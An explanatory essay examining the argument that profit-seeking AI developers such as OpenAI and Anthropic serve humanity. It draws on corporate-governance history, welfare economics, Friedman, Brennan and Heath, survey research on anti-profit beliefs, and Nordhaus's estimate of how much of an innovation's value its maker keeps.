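# Whether for-profit companies can be socially beneficial: the public-benefit argument used by AI firms and its limits

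## What do AI companies mean when they say profit serves the public?

The public-benefit argument is the claim that a company serves society by selling useful products, driving growth and earning profit. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) particularly need this argument because several of them have adopted the good of humanity as their formal purpose. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says its mission is to build AI responsibly "to benefit humanity". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, states in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors or trustees to act for the people or purpose they serve. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote "the long-term benefit of humanity" into its certificate of incorporation. Lévesque (2026) compared these statements in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and found the aspirations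 "remarkably similar", although the companies' legal forms differ.

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most valuable companies in the world. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its initial public offering at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The sale was to raise about $79 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Twelve days earlier, investors had reportedly put $11 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). OpenAI plans to list its own shares in 2027. People who buy at these prices expect a return, yet OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that presented its lack of shareholders as an advantage. Both companies have had to explain how they can serve both their investors and humanity.

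### The legal forms

A for-profit company may pay its earnings to its owners. Its shareholders normally elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Legal scholars dispute whether directors may also consider the interests of customers or the general public. In September 2023, Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this dispute matters less than it seems, because all the main ways of holding directors accountable push them towards shareholders' financial interests anyway.

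A nonprofit may earn a surplus too, but it may not distribute that surplus to owners, a rule lawyers call the non-distribution constraint. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas 2026) illustrates it with a cyclist who crosses Japan to raise money for a threatened library. She may deduct the costs of the trip, and everything else goes to the library, however much she raises. If she rides instead for backers who will keep whatever is left over, she is running a for-profit venture.

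A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, created the form in 2013. Amalgamated Bank and the online education platform Coursera are PBCs (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*), as are OpenAI and Anthropic.

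Restricted governance is a broader term for any arrangement that limits investors' control or returns in favour of a mission. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints the company's directors. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors. The term also covers a cap on what investors can earn, which OpenAI had from 2019 to 2025. PBC status on its own restricts investors less than any of these, because it changes what directors must weigh but still lets shareholders choose them.

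### The argument in four premises

Economists have a simple way to describe what a sale is worth. Consumer surplus is what buyers would have paid for a product minus what they did pay. Producer surplus is what the seller receives minus what it cost to supply the product. Suppose someone would pay $50 a month for a chatbot, the subscription costs $20, and serving her costs the company $12. She gains $30 and the company gains $8. Other people may gain or lose as well: an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the sale, such as the smoke from a factory or the wider good that comes of educating a child. So:

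social value = consumer surplus + producer surplus + external benefits − external costs

The company's accounts show only the $8, but much of the public-benefit argument concerns the other terms. AI companies rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but their statements over the past decade amount to four premises.

1. **The products are worth more to users than they cost.** In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May of that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described people using ChatGPT for scientific work, coding and serious health problems, and wanting more of it than the company could supply. By the company's count in December 2024, over 300 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them without paying, so that whatever they would have paid was consumer surplus.

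2. **Growth and discovery spread the gains further.** Users make things that benefit people who never touch the product. Altman expects them to "build incredible things for each other". OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, counts "turbocharging scientific discovery" among the company's aims.

3. **Profit attracts the capital that frontier AI needs.** Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day, and training them takes enormous amounts of computing power. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it came to need "far more capital, than we could obtain with donations". It had raised $137 million in cash gifts. By July 2026, Deutscher relates, its commitments for chips and data centres reportedly exceeded $665 billion. What draws money on this scale is mostly the prospect of profit: Lévesque cites an operating loss of $1.26 billion at Anthropic on revenue of $33.2 billion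 in the first nine months of 2026.

4. **A careful company at the frontier can influence how AI develops.** Rivals copy its practices, and it can study the risks of the strongest systems because it builds them. OpenAI put it this way in 2024: its impact is "not just what we create ourselves, but how we influence others". Anthropic speaks of a "race to the top", meaning competition that pulls rivals towards safer conduct.

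The premises about products and growth could be true of any successful software firm or good supermarket, even one with no interest in humanity. The mission appears in the capital premise only as the thing the money is for. Only the influence premise depends on the company's character, because a careless developer at the frontier would also have influence, but of the wrong kind.

Both companies also promise charitable giving. Taylor wrote that the more OpenAI succeeds as a business, the more money the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees it, will have available to spend. In October 2025 he valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion and announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund, and its founders say they will give away four-fifths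 of what they own, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. A company could give in this way whatever it sold, and the gifts grow in value only if its share price rises.

### Two conclusions

People draw two different conclusions from these premises, often in the same breath:

(a) the company does good on the whole;

(b) investors' control of the company therefore needs no special limit.

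The premises, if true, support (a). They do not yield (b), because (a) concerns a total and (b) concerns what happens in particular decisions.

Suppose an AI developer makes 100 important decisions in a year. In 99 of them, the most profitable choice is also the best one for the public, and each adds one unit of social value. In the remaining case, the company releases a model before its safety tests are finished, which is very profitable but reduces social value by 40 units. The year's total is 59, so the company has done good overall. But if someone with no stake in the profits had been able to stop that one release, and had otherwise left the company alone, the total would have been 99. Such a limit is worth having even at a company that deserves its good reputation, and that reputation is little evidence of how the company will choose when profit conflicts with its mission.

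Profit and public benefit can conflict in a single large decision. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, but his offer so far exceeded their advisers' valuation of the company that, according to Gadinis, refusing it would have breached their fiduciary duties. Any good Twitter had done before then did not change that obligation. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, made a more general point about Anthropic, telling Ortutay that the real test comes if public benefit "becomes costly".

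Getting from (a) to (b) requires a further premise. It could be that profit and mission never seriously conflict, that laws, customers and reputation already settle such conflicts in the public's favour, or that limits on investors do more harm than they prevent, most obviously by driving capital away. The last of these draws on the capital premise. OpenAI made a similar argument in December 2024, when it explained that investors at the scale it now needed wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The influence premise supports the opposite conclusion, because if the benefit depends on the company staying careful, something has to keep it careful once investors have a great deal to gain from haste.

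Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asserts (b) outright. According to O'Brien and Beaty, Altman told reporters in May 2025 that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", but that OpenAI did not want to be one. Lévesque thinks the leading companies share the view that AI matters too much to leave to purely corporate incentives, though she also finds that they all end up settling tensions in favour of financial interest. The companies disagree with their critics, and to some extent with their own earlier positions, about how strong the limits should be.

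### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI (2015) announced itself that December as a non-profit research company that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders reasoned that researchers free from financial obligations could focus better on human impact, and they wanted a leading institution that could put a good outcome for all above its self-interest. "Our aim is to build value for everyone rather than shareholders", they wrote. They would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. The announcement reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) calls for spreading AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", while the copy now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible".

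Altman was blunter in a 2017 interview that Latsonas quotes: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

By March 2019 OpenAI had changed course and created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, saying it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and talent (OpenAI, 2019). Investors could earn a return up to a cap, set at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything beyond it would belong to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Latsonas reports that Altman described the arrangement as "some of the benefits of capitalism—but not too much". At the time, OpenAI believed it could build the most value by developing technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return once it had created safe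 AGI (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work).

In its December 2024 statement, OpenAI said that in 2020 it needed to show revenue before it could raise more capital, "so we built our first product". It also said the product let it start delivering the "benefits" part of its mission without waiting for AGI. The statement proposed turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would run and control the business, while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in health care, education and science.

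A little over four months later, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but it still dropped the profit cap. In the May 2025 letter, Altman explained that a cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". He estimated that serving everyone would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. He now described ChatGPT as one of the "most direct fulfillments of our mission we can imagine". In October, with the new structure complete, Taylor wrote that PBC status "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". OpenAI repeats this claim in its standing description, *Our structure*.

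In 2015, OpenAI's founders wanted to keep profit away from the research. In 2019 OpenAI treated profit as a way to pay for that research, and by 2025 as something close to a measure of success. Its view of competition also changed. In 2019 it feared a race that would make it hard to put safety first, and said it would merge with a like-minded rival to avoid one, even if its investors got nothing. In 2024 it cited "vibrant competition" as a sign of its good influence.

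OpenAI says it learned that progress depends on computing power far more than anyone there had thought, and that ordinary people could use the technology directly. Latsonas doubts this account. He compares the company to a friend who lectures everyone for years about eating meat and then orders a steak, and he suspects that OpenAI came to understand its commitment less strictly. Both explanations could be true. The need for computing power is a good reason to take investors' money, but it doesn't answer the founders' original worry that investors' claims would distort the company's decisions. In 2019 OpenAI addressed that worry with a cap on investors' returns and a signed agreement about which obligations came first. Since 2025 it has relied on the nonprofit's power to appoint directors and on the PBC's duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit.

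### Anthropic's version

Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so it had no reversal to explain. Its fullest statement of the argument is *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the 2023 post that introduced its trust. Anthropic wrote that for most day-to-day decisions, public benefit is not at odds with commercial success, and the two are "often strongly synergistic". It argued that useful safety research requires frontier models, which commercial success helps pay for, and that a company can draw its rivals into a race to the top only if it is a viable competitor itself, technically and commercially.

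The same post contains an argument against conclusion (b). Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms. The general public has no contract with the company and no way to charge for the harm it suffers or pay for the good it receives. Anthropic reasoned that the larger these externalities are, the less one should expect ordinary corporate governance to serve the public, and that AI's externalities may be larger than any before, from threats to national security to great gains in health. Anthropic thought PBC status was insufficient because it lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to the public. So it set up the trust with "extreme events" in mind. The trustees would stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and consider questions such as whether the company's leaders had reason to check a model for catastrophic risks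 before rushing to release it.

In October 2026, on the first page of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic warned prospective investors of its "novel capital and corporate governance structure". The trust elects most of the directors, and the founders hold a narrow majority of the other votes. Anthropic also says there that it must balance investors' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

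Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry, thought the emphasis had moved after a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company", and that it plays down the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads the core of the business plan as having AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

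## When does seeking profit benefit people other than the owners?

The premises about useful products and growth are much older than AI. Adam Smith gave the classic version in *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776. He argued that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide people's dinner because they profit from selling it, whether or not they are kind. A baker who wants more money must make bread that customers prefer to a competitor's, or sell it for less. When bread runs short, its price rises, which draws more people into baking. Smith wrote that each merchant is "led by an invisible hand" to serve an end he never intended.

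Smith didn't think this happened everywhere. He complained that when people in the same trade meet, the talk usually turns to schemes to raise prices. In *For-Profit Business as Civic Virtue*, the philosopher Jason Brennan notes that Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* partly because businesses and governments were colluding to destroy wealth, and that he thought profit-seeking served the common good only within the right institutions. Economists have since worked out fairly precisely what those institutions must achieve.

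### The first welfare theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu separately gave general proofs of what economists call the first welfare theorem. They showed that, under certain conditions, an economy is Pareto efficient when prices have settled at levels where people want to buy exactly as much of everything as others want to sell. This means that no rearrangement of production and consumption could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

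To outline the proof, suppose a rearrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ann's new collection of goods must cost more than she had to spend, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new collection must cost at least as much as they had to spend, or they could have bought it and had money left to make themselves better off. The new goods would therefore cost more in total than everyone's combined income. But that income equals the value of what people own, including their labour, plus firms' profits, and each firm has already chosen its most profitable output at those prices. The economy cannot produce a more valuable total, so the rearrangement is impossible.

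That last step depends on firms seeking profit. If they were not trying to maximize profit, they might leave a more valuable set of goods unmade.

The proof relies on conditions that textbooks state more technically. In plain words, the main ones are:

- Competition. No buyer or seller is big enough to set the price.
- Informed buyers. Ann knows what she is buying, so her choices are a good guide to what benefits her.
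- No externalities. Nobody gains or loses from what strangers make and buy, unless they can charge for the harm or pay for the benefit.

No real market fully meets all of these conditions, and the theorem is most useful as a checklist for finding where markets might fail. It also doesn't address fairness. An economy in which one man owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, since making anyone else better off would make him worse off.

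### A worked example

Suppose a service costs $8 per user to supply and sells for $20. Three people buy it, valuing it at $25, $60 and $200. The third perhaps runs a business on it. The table shows what each sale is worth, first with no effect on outsiders and then with $100 of harm to outsiders per user.

| Value to the user | Consumer surplus | Producer surplus | Social value, no harm | Social value, $100 harm |
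|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $5 | $12 | $17 | −$83 |
| $60 | $40 | $12 | $52 | −$48 |
| $200 | $180 | $12 | $192 | $92 |
| Total | $225 | $36 | $261 | −$39 |

Without the harm, this example shows the public-benefit argument at its strongest. The company makes $36 and its customers gain $225, more than six times as much, even though the company may never have considered their welfare.

With the harm, society loses $39, but the company still makes $36 and its customers are as happy as before. Neither the company's accounts nor a survey of its users would show the harm.

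Banning the service would still be a mistake, because the sale to the $200 user is worth $92 after subtracting the harm. A tax of $100 per user would be better. It would raise the company's cost to $108 per user, so the other two users would drop out and only the sale worth making would go ahead.

Market power also breaks the link between profit and public benefit. At $20, everyone who values the service above its cost gets it. A company with no rivals can make more by charging $200. It then sells to one person and makes $192, while the other two go without and the total gain falls from $261 to $192. If the company could charge each user exactly what the service was worth to them, it would serve all three again and the total gain would return to $261. That outcome would be efficient, but the owners would keep the entire gain.

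A sale can also leave society worse off when the buyer is misinformed. Suppose the person who expects $60 of value gets only $4. He loses $16 and the company earns its usual $12, so society is $4 worse off. The company also has a reason to keep him misinformed, since it would lose the sale if he knew the truth. Often he would find out and stop paying, but buyers of some services, such as care for a frail relative, struggle to judge quality even afterwards.

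One of these failures can offset another. If the product causes the $100 of harm and its maker has no rivals, the company charges $200, serves one user, and society gains $92. At the lower price, society lost $39. The high price happens to help society because it limits the use of a harmful product. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956 that once one condition for efficiency fails, meeting more of the others may make things worse. The "vibrant competition" that OpenAI welcomes is good for society only if the harm to outsiders is small or somebody makes the companies pay for it.

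Surplus is also an imperfect measure because it counts benefits in dollars. The $200 user may be richer than the $25 user, who may need the service more.

### Friedman: profit within the rules

Suppose the company's managers learn of the $100 of harm, and no law requires them to do anything about it. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued that they should leave the matter to government. He wrote that an executive is an employee of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's own interest requires is spending other people's money. Shareholders pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or workers through lower wages. Friedman compared this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it without being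 elected.

Friedman also had practical doubts. An executive knows how to run his company, but that doesn't make him an expert on inflation or poverty. If he sacrifices profit for social goals, shareholders may dismiss him and customers may leave for less scrupulous producers. Friedman concluded that the only social responsibility of business is to make as much money as it can "within the rules of the game", meaning open and free competition without deception or fraud.

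Those rules cover competition and, roughly, informed buyers. Dealing with externalities is mostly the state's job. Friedman accepted that some politics is unavoidable, but he thought people who want cleaner air than the law requires should persuade their fellow citizens to vote for it.

Friedman's comparison with taxation also counts against his argument. In the example, outsiders bear $300 of harm that nobody voted for, and it is at least as natural to say that the company is taxing them. His ideal is a market in which "no individual can coerce any other" and anyone who does not benefit can stay out, which the outsiders here cannot do.

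Friedman's faith in the vote assumes that the people harmed can vote and that legislators learn of the harm in time. Some victims live abroad or are not yet born. An executive may know little about inflation, but his company often knows more about the hazards of its own product than any legislature does. Companies also help write the rules they must follow, and Friedman put no limit on what an executive may spend to change them.

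Friedman's point about consent is stronger, but it supports ordinary shareholder control less than people often suppose. He objected to managers who spend their owners' money without permission, but his essay gives no reason why owners should refuse permission. He allowed that owners may want something other than money. A group might set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and its manager would then owe his loyalty to that purpose. A sole proprietor may give up profit as he pleases, because the money is his. By the same reasoning, investors have little to complain about if they buy shares knowing that the directors must weigh the public interest, as Anthropic's prospectus states.

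Friedman would probably still have distrusted the prospectus. He shared Adam Smith's scepticism about people who "affected to trade for the public good", and he thought that companies often used talk of social responsibility to disguise self-interest, as when a large employer improves its town because that makes it easier to hire. But he could not tell executives to stop without contradicting himself, because if the hypocrisy was profitable, he would be asking them to put social responsibility ahead of profit.

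### Brennan and Brown: business as civic virtue

Brennan's paper, published in 2012, is about good citizens rather than good managers. He wanted to show that people can exercise civic virtue by running or working for a business just as well as by voting, volunteering or serving in the army. He has four premises:

1. Civic virtue means being able, and strongly enough disposed, to put the common good ahead of purely private ends.
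2. Acting virtuously means doing the right thing for good reasons and with the right feelings, and knowing what one is doing.
3. The common good depends on individuals' interests. Something serves it by helping most citizens to live according to their own idea of a good life.
4. In the proper institutional setting, for-profit business strongly tends to create the wealth and opportunity that help people to do so.

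The founders of Google, or a man who makes good guitar amplifiers, could therefore be exercising civic virtue at work, provided they have the right motives and their work actually promotes the common good.

Brennan supports the last premise with a thought experiment about a magic wand that makes everyone fifteen times richer over 200 years. The wand hurts some people, and governments have to correct its mistakes, but it still serves the common good. Brennan then replaces the wand with a wise but imperfect queen who gets the same result by giving instructions and rewarding good work. Anyone could serve the common good by working for her. Finally, Brennan replaces the queen with a market, where prices take the place of her instructions, and argues that if working for the queen serves the common good, so does working for the market.

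The analogy is persuasive for a market economy as a whole, but people work for particular firms, and some of those may do harm, just as the queen might have sent some of her subjects on a disastrous errand. Brennan agrees that some businesses undermine the common good, but says he needs to show only a general tendency. He also restricts his claim to markets with whatever regulation they need to work adequately. When a company is in a new industry with few rules, its critics dispute whether that condition holds.

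Brennan answers several objections by pointing out that they apply to politics too. Voters and soldiers can also do great harm, and most of them make only a tiny difference. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks civic virtue belongs only in politics, but it doesn't show that a given company does good, and Brennan doesn't claim it does. He says his thesis would hold even if every businessperson who ever lived were a sociopath.

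Brown (2019), in *Beyond Profit and Politics*, replied to this line of thought by asking what citizens owe one another. Some people take on burdensome political work that benefits everyone. Brown argues that ordinary profit-maximising work cannot reciprocate this, though a special class of things that people do in their jobs can. One reason to agree is that customers have already paid the company for what it sells, so it is hard to see how selling a subscription also reciprocates the work of people who sat through years of hearings on consumer law. Brennan could answer that the users in the example received $225 more in value than they paid. But some of the people who did the political work may not be users, and a company that depends on good laws while lobbying to weaken them owes those people even more.

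### Heath: no profiting from market failure

Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, bases his ethics for managers on the conditions of the welfare theorem. He calls this the market failures approach, and his main papers on it are collected in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). Competing companies try to take each other's customers and sometimes ruin each other, which would be bad behaviour between neighbours. Heath argues that society tolerates this because price competition leads to efficient results, so companies may seek profit only in ways that serve that purpose. They may profit from making better products or cutting their costs, but not from keeping buyers ignorant, shutting out rivals or shifting their costs onto outsiders, even where the law would allow it. They also may not lobby against regulation that would correct these failures, a restriction missing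 from Friedman's rules.

Heath also separates a manager's own interest from the firm's profit. Berkey's *What Should Business Ethics Be?* repeats Heath's joke about a doctor who could make a lot of money from an operation the patient doesn't need. The doctor's income doesn't justify operating. Likewise, a manager's bonus doesn't justify a business decision, but the firm's profit can if competition turns it into a benefit for others.

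In the worked example, Friedman's manager sells to all three users until a law stops him. Heath's manager should treat the $100 of harm as if it were the company's own cost. But the company would then have to charge at least $108 while its rivals charged $20, and it would soon have no customers. This is Friedman's practical objection again, and it is serious. Heath's approach works very well for identifying the wrong, but a single firm often cannot correct it without a law or agreement that also binds its competitors.

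Other philosophers think Heath asks too little. Sinnicks, in *In Defence Of Wish Lists*, objects to his comparison of business ethics with medical and legal ethics. Society lets lawyers do things that would otherwise be wrong, such as harshly questioning a distressed witness, because nobody doubts the value of justice. Sinnicks argues that special skills and a distinctive practice are not enough to justify such an exemption, since torturers have those too. Because business contributes to prosperity only contingently, he thinks managers should answer to ordinary morality. Berkey objects that business affects so many things of moral importance that an ethics drawn from the manager's role is bound to leave some out. The distribution of wealth is a likely omission, because a perfectly efficient market can still leave people destitute.

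Both criticisms have merit, but accepting them would only add to Heath's restrictions. Even a reader who fully accepts the economic case for profit has to accept limits on profit-seeking, because the case depends on conditions that a company can profit by undermining.

### Does motive matter if the results are good?

Immanuel Kant, writing in 1785, imagined a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper did the right thing but earned no moral credit for it. The child gets the same goods at the same price whatever the shopkeeper's motive.

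Brennan similarly argues that someone who cares only about profit cannot have civic virtue, however much good she does. He accepts mixed motives, though, and admits that he teaches partly to keep his job and avoid humiliation. His test is whether a person would give something up for the common good if she had to. She may never have to, just as a father may be ready to make sacrifices for his children but, through good luck, never need to.

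Motive is irrelevant when adding up the good a company has already done, because $261 of social value is worth the same regardless of who created it or why. But motive does help predict what the company will do next. Suppose two companies sell the service in the example, one devoted to the public and one indifferent to it. They behave identically until somebody discovers the harm to outsiders, so even ten years of happy customers would not help anyone tell them apart. Once the harm is known, the devoted company might give up its $36. Motive therefore matters most where a market is furthest from the theorem's conditions, because self-interest is the worst guide to the public good there.

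Friedman wrote that "only people can have responsibilities", and the people who own and run a company change. Founders leave, and new shareholders, who paid a higher price for their shares, expect a return. The sincerity of today's executives is therefore some evidence about the company's decisions next year, but weaker evidence about its decisions in the next decade.

### Why many people distrust profit

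Many people see a conflict between profit and the public good even where economists see none. *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) explored this in seven studies. The participants were hundreds of Americans recruited online, according to *We have an ingrained anti-profit bias that blinds us* (Jarrett, 2017).

In the first two studies, which covered real firms and industries, the more profitable people thought a business was, the more harm they thought it did. *The Psychology of People Against Profit*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It, gives figures from an earlier version of the research. Participants rated 40 firms from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, on how much profit they made and how valuable they were to society. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.62, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. For whole industries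 it was −0.67. Participants were also good at guessing which firms made money, and the correlation between firms' actual profits and their rated value to society was nearly as strong, at −0.57.

These correlations probably exaggerate how uniform opinion was, because averaging many people's ratings hides their disagreements. Individually, 66% of participants associated higher profit with lower social value when they rated firms, and 30% associated it with higher value. For industries, the figures were 91% and 9%.

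In the third study, the researchers described imaginary organisations and changed only whether they called them "for-profit" or "non-profit". People expected more harm from the for-profit ones. The earlier version of this experiment used five cases, including an organisation making small, high-interest loans to poor people and one selling Fair Trade coffee. Rotterdam School of Management's *Why people distrust companies that make profit* (2018) reports that in the fourth study, participants imagined themselves as the chief executive of a company, and most believed that worse business practices would raise its profit.

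In the last three studies, people became less negative about profit when researchers reminded them that customers can choose between competing firms, that a bad reputation reduces sales, or that companies learn from profits which innovations people want. Prompts to think about the long run had the same effect, but prompts to think about the short run did not. According to Jarrett, people's ordinary judgments matched those they made when told to assume that customers had few choices and no information about firms' reputations.

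So people seem by default to picture a market in which competition and information have failed. That picture is probably too gloomy for a bakery on a busy street, but it could be right for a monopoly or a product whose risks nobody outside the company understands. The prompts improved people's opinion of profit by describing the conditions under which profit tends to be beneficial. A psychology experiment can't establish whether a particular company operates under those conditions.

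The research does not show that any given company is beneficial, or even that profitable companies generally are. It did compare public opinion with a commercial rating of firms' social responsibility, and found that better-rated firms tended to have higher incomes. But a commentary on downes.ca (2017) questioned whether those ratings are trustworthy and why the relationship should be linear. Rich companies can also more easily afford the programmes that earn good ratings. And a rating of conduct is very different from a measure of social value, which can vary widely even when profit does not. The company in the worked example makes $36 whether it adds $261 to society or takes $39 away.

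The findings are also open to question. FORRT's *Anti-profit beliefs*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat the work, in 2021, with mixed results.

Some distrust of profit is reasonable. In an experiment that Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) reported, people gave 40% less to a literacy organisation when they believed it was a for-profit venture with a social mission. Donors who cannot check where their money goes have good reason to prefer an organisation that is not allowed to pay it out to owners.

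Barcellos and Emett (2025), in *Profit-Fueled Corporate Cynicism*, surveyed 1,225 American adults, who on average thought that about half of all public companies commit misconduct such as false accounting in any given year, far above the documented rates. They also ran six experiments, with 1,197 participants in total, on the causes of this cynicism and how companies might reduce it. In one, people read a summary of a company's disclosures that presented it as either maximising profit or having aims beyond profit. Reading about broader aims made people less cynical, whether they had just watched a video about profit benefiting everyone or one about profit coming at other people's expense. In another experiment, the effect held even among political conservatives and people taking an investor's point of view.

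The participants were responding to the company's description of itself and had no record of its conduct to check it against. A company can therefore gain trust by announcing a mission, even if it never gives up any profit for it. Friedman's suspicion of businessmen who advertise their social conscience applies equally to AI developers.

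## How much of the value of new technology reaches the public?

In the worked example, which used made-up numbers, the service brought its customers $225 and its maker $36. Economists have tried to measure the real split for American technology since the Second World War and, more recently, for AI chatbots. Appropriability is their term for the share of an innovation's total value that the innovator keeps as profit. When it is low, a company can make its owners rich and still leave most of the value to other people.

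### Nordhaus's 2.2%

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) gives the best-known estimate of how much of the value of new technology innovators capture. Based on data on American business from 1948 to 2001, it puts their share at 2.2%.

He counted only the extra profit a firm makes because it has come up with something new. Investors expect some return for putting up money and bearing risk, whether or not the firm invents anything, and he treated this normal return as a cost. He named the extra profit after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who put innovation at the centre of his account of capitalism.

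No statistical office records the extra profit that firms earn from innovation, so Nordhaus inferred it from profit margins. Suppose a new process cuts the cost of making a lamp from $10 to $9. Buyers get the whole gain if the price also falls by a dollar, but if the price doesn't change, the firm keeps the gain as a wider margin. So if innovators keep much of the value they create, margins across the economy should be wider when productivity is growing fast. Nordhaus found that an extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with margins about 0.4 to 0.5 of a percentage point wider. That is small, because the extra growth lowers costs by another 1% every year, while the margin widens only once.

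His model connects the two like this:

μ = αh / (λ − h)

Here μ is innovators' extra profit as a share of output, and h is yearly productivity growth. α is the share of a new gain that the innovator keeps in the first year, and λ is the rate at which that share shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the idea or something better comes along. Firms keep a share α of the gains from this year's innovations, a bit less of the gains from last year's, and so on. Adding up these profits gives roughly αh/λ. The formula also has h in the denominator because costs used to be higher, which makes old savings larger relative to today's costs.

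Nordhaus could not estimate α and λ together from the data, so he set λ at 20% a year, based on studies of patent renewals and of how quickly research loses its value. This gave him an α of about 7%. With productivity growing at 1% a year, the formula then gives innovators' extra profit as 0.07 × 0.01 / 0.19, or 0.37% of output. The estimate of α depends heavily on λ, rising from 1.5% to 21% as λ goes from 10% to 40%, although the average estimate of μ hardly changes. He also tried to measure the erosion directly but got nonsensical results, probably because profits and productivity both rise and fall with the business cycle.

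To get from 7% to 2.2%, one has to follow an innovation through time. Suppose it saves society $100 in its first year, and the saving lasts for ever and grows with the economy at 3% a year. The innovator keeps $7 at first, about $3 after five years and about $1 after ten. If future money is discounted at 10% a year, the innovator's profits are worth $26 today and society's savings about $1,430. In symbols, with r for the discount rate and g for growth:

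innovator's share = α(r − g) / (λ + r − g)

This simple version gives 1.8%. It gives Nordhaus's 2.2% if α is 8.3%, the average of his eight main estimates. His own range was 1.3% to 3.3%.

### What follows from a low average

The 2.2% counts only innovators' extra profit, not everything investors receive. By Nordhaus's estimate, that extra profit made up only 3.8% of all corporate profits in the period. The rest was mostly ordinary return on capital, along with what firms earned from market power. The 2.2% is also a share of a very broad total, which included productivity gains that no firm could have owned, such as those from public research and from workers getting better at their jobs.

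The figure is also an average over half a century and most of the economy. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the paper, contrasts weather forecasting, where knowledge is public and nobody can keep the gains, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let a company keep a large part of them.

Some people apply Nordhaus's average to individual fortunes. In June 2026, after Elon Musk became the first trillionaire, an article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, cited it as strong evidence that his customers' gains are or will be a huge multiple of his own. That may be true, but an average can't establish it for one person, and the article concedes that Tesla profited from government mandates and tariffs. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation would imply that the company will create $68 trillion of value, which Nordhaus's data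 don't support.

The article is more helpful on why the average is low. In its example, every household buys a product once a week. An innovator cuts the product's cost from $1.80 to $1.50 and makes about $1.4 billion in the year before anyone copies him. Competition then lowers the price, and buyers gain about $42 billion over the next twenty years. The innovator gets 3.2% of the total gain. If his rivals had needed ten years to copy him, followed by the same twenty years of low prices, he would have gotten 25%.

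So the public gets most of the value largely because innovators lose control of their ideas. The owners of innovative companies would prefer to keep control for longer, which would make the companies more attractive to investors but leave the public a smaller share of the value. Nordhaus doubted that internet companies could do this, since information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. He calculated that investors in the late 1990s had priced these companies as if they would keep about 90% of the value they created. If investors had assumed 7%, the expected productivity boom would have added $410 billion to the companies' value instead of $5.8 trillion.

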